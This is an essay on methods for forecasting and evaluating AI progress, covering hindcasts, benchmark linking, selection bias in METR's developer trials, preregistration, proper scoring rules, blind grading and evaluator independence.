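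These margins may still be too narrow, because Farmer and Lafond selected their technologies with hindsight. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They chose which to drop using each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. The hindcast therefore probably makes trends look more dependable than they were. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they removed random halves of the 53, but the technologies that remained had all improved.

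### Hindcasts of AI progress

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting methods on 38 language models. They fitted each method to the oldest models, predicted the scores of the next group, then added that group to the data and repeated.

The best method Pimpale and colleagues tested used a model's release date to predict a summary of its scores on many benchmarks, then used that summary to predict its score on a particular benchmark. The typical error on frontier models was 8 percentage points, compared with 9.5 when the middle step predicted Chatbot Arena ratings instead, and 12.5 when the score was predicted directly from the release date. They chose the Chatbot Arena method for their real forecasts because its data covered nearly all the newest models.

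Those forecasts were for January 2026, so they can be compared with the results that Epoch AI reports for the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues' forecast | Median of 421 human forecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |

The first miss was smaller than the hindcast suggested, and the second was much larger. The hindcast used exams and reasoning questions, whereas Cybench tests agents on tasks from hacking competitions. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that they left out recent gains from letting models compute for longer before answering.

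The formula and the human forecasters made nearly the same errors. Enthusiasm about AI doesn't affect a formula's forecasts, so this is some evidence that the human errors came from surprising results rather than from enthusiasm. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that the forecasters had not extrapolated the same trends.

A hindcast is most informative when it includes a difficult period. Ho and colleagues deliberately started one in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and extended the straight line for their capability index. The line slightly underestimated the following year's progress, so it predicted fairly well through one major change in how companies train models. A hindcast can't test how well the line would predict progress through changes that haven't happened yet.

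They also tested a method for detecting acceleration on simulated data, where they knew the true pace. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also gave false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. If the pace doubles in one period out of five and the method always detects it, only about 40% of its alarms will be correct. On real data, the method estimated that progress had become 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just below the twofold threshold for an alarm.

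Hindcasts can have selection effects too. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, fits METR's trend to models from before coding agents became popular and compares the line with later models. It follows METR's rule of excluding models with horizons above 16 hours, which METR can't measure reliably. But if two equally good models are near that limit, the rule removes the one with the luckier result, which pulls the end of the trend down slightly.

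Forecasters must also decide how much weight to give old data. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested 19 unchanging models on questions from different years. A model's score on the latest year's questions predicted its score on the next year's with about a third less error than its average score over all earlier years did. But Farmer and Lafond found that cost forecasts improved as they used more years of data. The results are compatible because Farmer and Lafond started each forecast from the latest cost and used the older data only to estimate the pace of change. Even for that purpose, old data is misleading if the pace has changed, as it seems to have done for AI in 2024.

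An AI forecaster may already know the answers. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) identifies two leaks. A model that searches the web can find reports from after the event, and a newer model may have seen the outcome in training. To prevent both, *Hindcast* replays old prediction-market questions with a fixed copy of Reddit and shows the model only posts from before a chosen date, when the outcome was in neither the posts nor the training data. However, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the time between the end of a model's training data and the present is shrinking, which leaves fewer questions to test it on, most of them short-range. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench avoids both leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet.

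Human analysts who hindcast AI progress have a similar problem. They already know that reasoning models succeeded and may choose curves that fit that outcome, and limiting them to a fixed copy of the internet would not remove that knowledge.

### Linking an old test to a new one

To measure inflation, statisticians price a basket of goods, which they regularly change. Suppose the old basket costs $100 in January and $110 in June, when they switch to a new one that costs $55. By December, the new basket costs $60.50, a rise of 10%. Because they priced both baskets in June, they can tell that the drop from $110 to $55 comes from the switch and not from falling prices. They apply the 10% rise to the June index of 110, which gives 121 for December.

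AI assessors can link two tests in the same way, through models that have taken both. For time horizons, one can fit

log₂(new horizon) = α + β · log₂(old horizon)

If β is 1, the new test multiplies every horizon by the same factor, and the doubling time stays the same. If β is 1.2, each doubling on the old test counts as 1.2 doublings on the new one, and progress looks 20% faster.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) estimates β for METR's January 2026 change of tasks at 1.21 (interval 1.02 to 1.39), based on seven models. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.21 gives about 137 days, close to the 131 days that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports for the new tasks. So most of the apparent speed-up came from stretching the scale. The link doesn't show which scale is better, because a test that stretches the differences between models may be more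 or less accurate.

The answer can also depend on the units. Costa linked two versions of a broad exam, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, through six models. β was 0.98 on a logistic scale, 1.31 in percentage points and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. The gaps between models were therefore about the same size on both exams when measured on the logistic scale, but nearly twice as large on MMLU-Pro when measured on the logarithmic scale.

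Six or seven models are too few for a precise link. Costa calculates that these comparisons could reliably detect only departures of about 25% from β = 1, and that detecting a departure of 10% would take roughly 23 to 31 shared models. Assessors could need fewer if they picked models from across the whole range of old scores instead of using whichever ones they had already tested.

Ho and colleagues' capability index links 38 benchmarks at once. To get enough overlap, they left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They suspect they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Their method also depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much.

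### Missing people, tasks and models

Assessors can give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. Suppose 30% of the researchers invited to Grace and colleagues' survey were in Asia, but only 25% of respondents were, because of the lower response rate there. If the respondents in Asia gave dates 11 years earlier than the rest, as respondents with a first degree from Asia did on average, weighting their answers to count for 30% of the total would make the average date about half a year earlier.

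Reweighting assumes that, within each group, the people who responded resemble those who didn't. That may hold when the groups are defined by where people live and how often they are cited, but it fails if optimism affects who responds within a group. The equivalent assumption about tasks fails in METR's second trial of AI coding tools, where developers withheld tasks because they expected AI to help with them.

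The economist James Heckman developed a method for such cases in the 1970s. It models the outcome and the decision to take part together. For the coding tasks, one could write

time saved = μ + ε, and the developer submits the task if c + u > 0

where μ is the true average saving, ε is how far a task differs from it, *c* sets the share of tasks that developers submit, and u stands for unobserved reasons to submit one. If u and ε both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ, then

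average saving on submitted tasks = μ + ρ · σ · φ(c)/Φ(c)

where σ is the spread of savings, φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(c) is the share of tasks submitted. Suppose developers submit 70% of their tasks, σ is 30 percentage points and ρ is −0.5, meaning that they tend to withhold the tasks on which AI saves most. The last term comes to about −7.5 points, so a measured saving of 4% would imply a true saving of about 11.5%.

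Estimating ρ is hard because analysts need something that changes people's willingness to take part but doesn't affect the outcome. Without it, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed bell curves. Pay might meet both conditions. If METR randomly offered some developers $50 an hour and others $150, the better-paid group would probably submit more of its tasks, and a difference in measured time savings between the groups would reveal the effect of selection. METR's actual pay cut can't be used this way, because pay fell for everyone while the tools were also changing.

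Bounds require fewer assumptions but give a range instead of a single number. In an invented example, developers withhold 30% of their tasks, AI saves 4% of the time on the rest, and it could save anything from 0% to 80% on the withheld ones. If both kinds of task take equally long without AI, the overall saving is at least

0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 0% = 2.8%

and at most

0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 80% = 26.8%

If the limits are right, the true saving must lie in this range. If AI could also slow the withheld tasks down by 19%, as it did on average in METR's first trial, the lower bound would fall to −2.9%, and we could no longer be sure that AI helps at all. But if AI saves at least as much on the withheld tasks as on the others, the lower bound rises to 4%. METR reasons this way when it calls its measured saving a likely lower bound.

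The 4% saving in the example is what METR measured for its 47 new developers, but the interval runs from a 9% loss to a 15% saving. Using those figures in the example widens the range to between −6.3% and 34.5%. We also don't know what share of tasks was missing, because METR reported only the share of developers who withheld some.

Reweighting cannot correct for a group that is missing entirely. Costa collected public data on 62 selected AI models. None of the 35 with downloadable weights had a METR time horizon, and 19 of the other 27 had no estimate of training compute. Only seven models, none of them downloadable, had both figures. Reweighting those seven cannot show how training compute relates to time horizon among downloadable models.

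Preventing the gaps is usually better. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and experiments with fixed tasks that developers don't choose. Another option is to have each developer use AI for all of their tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks but more reason to refuse to take part. METR adds that this design is worse at detecting an effect.

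### Choosing the tasks before the results

A test represents real work only if its makers draw tasks from a defined population, such as every software task that a company's engineers finished in March. The sample can be small. With 200 randomly chosen tasks, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points, whether the company finished 5,000 tasks or 500,000. People can grade 200 results by hand, so the test makers don't have to leave out tasks that take judgement to grade.

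METR's developer trials, which used tasks from programmers' own to-do lists, and OpenAI's tests on its staff's work are among the closest approaches so far to testing AI on a random sample of real work. Both gave less favorable results than benchmarks did. Neither is a random sample of work in general, since the developers chose which tasks to submit and OpenAI's tasks come from one unusual company.

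Even a perfectly representative sample of tasks can mislead if the mix of tasks changes over time. Some of METR's developers said they attempted different types of task once they had AI agents. At the success rates that OpenAI measured for monitoring and launching training runs, moving 20% of all tasks from launching to monitoring would raise overall success by almost nine points without any improvement in the agents. As with prices, assessors can correct for this by keeping the mix of tasks fixed when they compare two dates and reporting the new mix separately.

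Private tests deal with the risk that models have seen the answers. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, cite a finding that GPT-4 could fill in hidden MMLU answers in 57% of cases, well above chance. They propose exams with secret questions, which every model takes in the same sealed software environment. Each round, the examiners would retire some questions, publish them for inspection and write new ones.

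When the questions are secret, everyone has to trust the examiners, who could pick questions that suit a favoured company. To reduce the need for trust, Wohnig and colleagues want the examiners to publish a hash of the questions and answers beforehand. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. When the examiners later reveal some of the questions, anyone can recalculate the codes to check that nothing has changed, though this does not show that the questions were fair. Wohnig and colleagues had built a prototype but did not yet have results from it.

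Regularly replacing questions also makes long trends harder to measure, because scores on each new set must be linked to scores on the last. If every monthly link has an independent error of 2%, the accumulated error after two years is about 10% (2% × √24). Examiners can reduce this error by keeping a few secret questions in use throughout, though these may eventually leak.

Keeping a test private cannot rule out training on similar problems. If a company trains its models on thousands of newly written coding exercises, they will do better on a secret coding exam without having seen the questions.

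### Registering the measure and the curve

A team that preregisters its analysis publishes the tasks, the success rate, the type of curve and the rules for excluding models before testing any models. This prevents it from trying 32 versions of a chart and publishing the straightest.

Registering an analysis in advance matters more as models approach the limit of the task set. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that time horizons then become more sensitive to the choice of analysis. A team that registered its analysis could still make corrections like the one METR made to its curve fitting, but it would have to publish the planned result beside the corrected one, so readers could see whether corrections tended to favour one side.

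METR's chart has worked somewhat like a registered measure since March 2025, because anyone could compare later models with the published line. But the registration was incomplete, because METR later changed both the tasks and the fitting procedure.

*AI 2027* shows why forecasters need to record the exact curve they are predicting. The AI Futures Project could grade its time-horizon forecast using either its model or the faulty graph it had published, and the two gave very different results. If the team had registered one set of numbers, it would have had only one result to report. It says its newer model would have given a figure in between.

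### Sealed forecasts and scoring rules

A sealed forecast stays hidden until the submission deadline or until the outcome is known. Either way, other forecasters can't copy it, and if it stays hidden until the outcome is known, companies and investors can't react to it. A bad scoring rule can still reward forecasters for misreporting what they believe.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. A common one is the Brier score, (p − o)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster really believes that the probability is *q*, the expected score is

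q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on *p*, so the best choice is p = q. If the organisers instead use the plain distance between *p* and *o*, the expected score becomes q + p(1 − 2q). Someone who believes the chance is 60% then does best by saying 100%, so cautious forecasters have a reason to sound certain.

The logarithmic score, −ln(probability given to what happened), is also proper, and it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The probabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute reports for the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY results in its 2022 tournament give an average score of 2.20 for the superforecasters and 1.25 for the experts. The experts therefore gave about 2.6 times (e^0.95) as much probability to what happened. All three benchmarks test language models, so the experts' better score is closer to evidence of one good judgment about the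 pace of progress than of three.

Recorded forecasts also let readers check whether famous forecasters deserve their fame. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports how the project's staff ranked in the 2025 survey. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413, and eighth of the 138 who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Jonas Vollmer came tenth overall and Thomas Larsen 16th. All three did worst on a benchmark where they had overestimated progress.

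These good results are evidence that Kokotajlo's earlier success was more than luck. But the survey had only about a dozen questions. The group also named only staff who had agreed to have their names published with their forecasts, and people who did badly had more reason to refuse.

Written forecasts can correct people's memories of their own mistakes. A forecaster at Planned Obsolescence registered predictions in December 2024 and found a year later that they had been somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue. The forecaster remembered making the opposite mistakes in earlier years but couldn't check, because those predictions hadn't been clearly recorded.

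A good scoring rule can't make up for a flawed question. One question in the 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but the company abolished the category, so nobody could score the answers. The final result for RE-Bench came from one model on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks newer models might have scored higher. Some people had predicted RE-Bench scores above the estimated maximum of 1.82.

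Surveys that ask people to predict future opinions need particular care. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this figure as the probability of the scenario and changed the wording after critics objected. The two can differ greatly, because an expert who was certain that 23% of colleagues would choose "rapid" might consider the scenario impossible.

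Surveying the same people repeatedly shows how they revise their forecasts, which a one-off survey can't do. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Reporting only the median forecast leaves out both sources of variation.

Prizes can undo the benefits of a proper scoring rule. If only the top forecaster out of 413 gets attention, anyone who matches the sensible consensus is sure to lose. Ambitious forecasters then have an incentive to exaggerate and hope for an unusual year, which brings back the problem of forecasters becoming famous after one success. Organisers can avoid this by rewarding people according to their scores instead of their rank.

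### Blind grading

Blind grading hides which model produced an answer, so graders can't favour it for its name. Chatbot Arena does this on a large scale by having users vote before they learn which two models they compared. The 17-point gap between Singh and colleagues' two identical copies of a model gives a rough idea of how much noise remains.

Graders can sometimes tell which model wrote an answer even when its name is hidden. Singh and colleagues identified many anonymous models by asking the models who had made them, and AI graders can recognise their own style. Organisers can test for this by asking graders to guess who wrote each answer. If graders compare answers from two models and guess right 70 times out of 100, the result is very unlikely to be chance, and the grading is not really blind.

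Blind grading can also show whether standards have changed. METR rated evaluation designs from newer AI models more highly than those it had seen a year earlier. If assessors mixed old designs with new ones and removed the dates, they could check whether the old designs still failed. Without that check, the higher ratings could be due to better models or more generous graders.

Physicists sometimes hide the result of an experiment from themselves until they have finished looking for errors. An AI evaluator could likewise have staff search for faulty tasks and cheating before they see a model's overall score, so that a disappointing score wouldn't get more scrutiny than a pleasing one.

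### Joint studies by people who disagree

When critics reanalyse METR's data on their own, each side can blame the other's methods. Jonas Moss and METR's researchers resolved part of their disagreement over 80% horizons, but only after Moss had published. In a joint study, opponents agree on the tasks, grading and analysis beforehand, and each side writes down the results it expects.

Their predictions must differ for the study to be useful. Suppose a sceptic expects the 80% horizon on a company's real tasks to double once in the next year, and an optimist expects three doublings. Each gives a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling. If the horizon doubles 2.5 times, the ratio of the two probabilities is

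e^((1.5² − 0.5²)/2) = e¹ ≈ 2.7

in the optimist's favour. A reader who had thought both equally likely to be right should now give the optimist 73%. If the horizon doubled exactly twice, the study would not favour either of them.

Choosing the right question is harder than doing this calculation. Epoch AI describes a disagreement between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards such AI. A joint study of work that companies pay for might settle that, but another year of rising scores wouldn't.

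Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. They argue that decision-makers need a consensus less than they need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values.

The closest thing to a joint study by opponents in the 2025 record is the analysis of that year's forecasting survey, which Epoch AI wrote with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest. It reported some results that supported expectations of fast progress and others that went against them, such as forecasts for SWE-bench Verified that were too high. However, none of the partners was a committed sceptic.

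### When an outside evaluation is informative

An evaluator's income should not depend on the result. METR says it accepts no compensation for evaluating companies' models. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that governments and philanthropists support evaluation outside the AI companies. Complete independence is hard to achieve. For example, language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of Sarma and colleagues' own report, with people directing, checking and revising the text.

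The evaluator also needs enough access to find results the company would not welcome. It should choose the tests itself, see unreleased models when the claim concerns them, and publish a list of requests the company refused. METR sometimes evaluates models after release without involving their developers. This prevents the developer from influencing the evaluation, but METR also goes without the developer's private data. Such an evaluation couldn't have replaced METR's study at Anthropic, where including unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration.

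Finally, the evaluator needs the right to publish its conclusions whatever they are, and outsiders need to know that the evaluation took place. Suppose evaluators begin 20 studies, ten turn out favourable to the companies and ten unfavourable, and the companies block eight of the unfavourable ones. The public sees 12 reports, 83% of them favourable, although only 50% of all the studies were.

With a public register of evaluations, readers would know that eight of the 20 studies were missing and could calculate that between 50% and 90% had been favourable. They still wouldn't know the exact share, but companies would gain less from blocking a report. METR's agreement with Anthropic provided some of this transparency, because METR could publish its overall conclusions and say that Anthropic had removed evidence.

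Evaluators should also be independent of each other. In Costa's collection of 71 benchmark results and other measurements, 73% came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa adds up the squares of each source's share and gets 0.542, which is as concentrated as 1.85 (1/0.542) equally large sources would be. If METR's tasks favour some kinds of model, repeating its measurements won't reveal that bias. A second group could reveal it by using its own tasks, human timings and graders, if it tested many of the same models.
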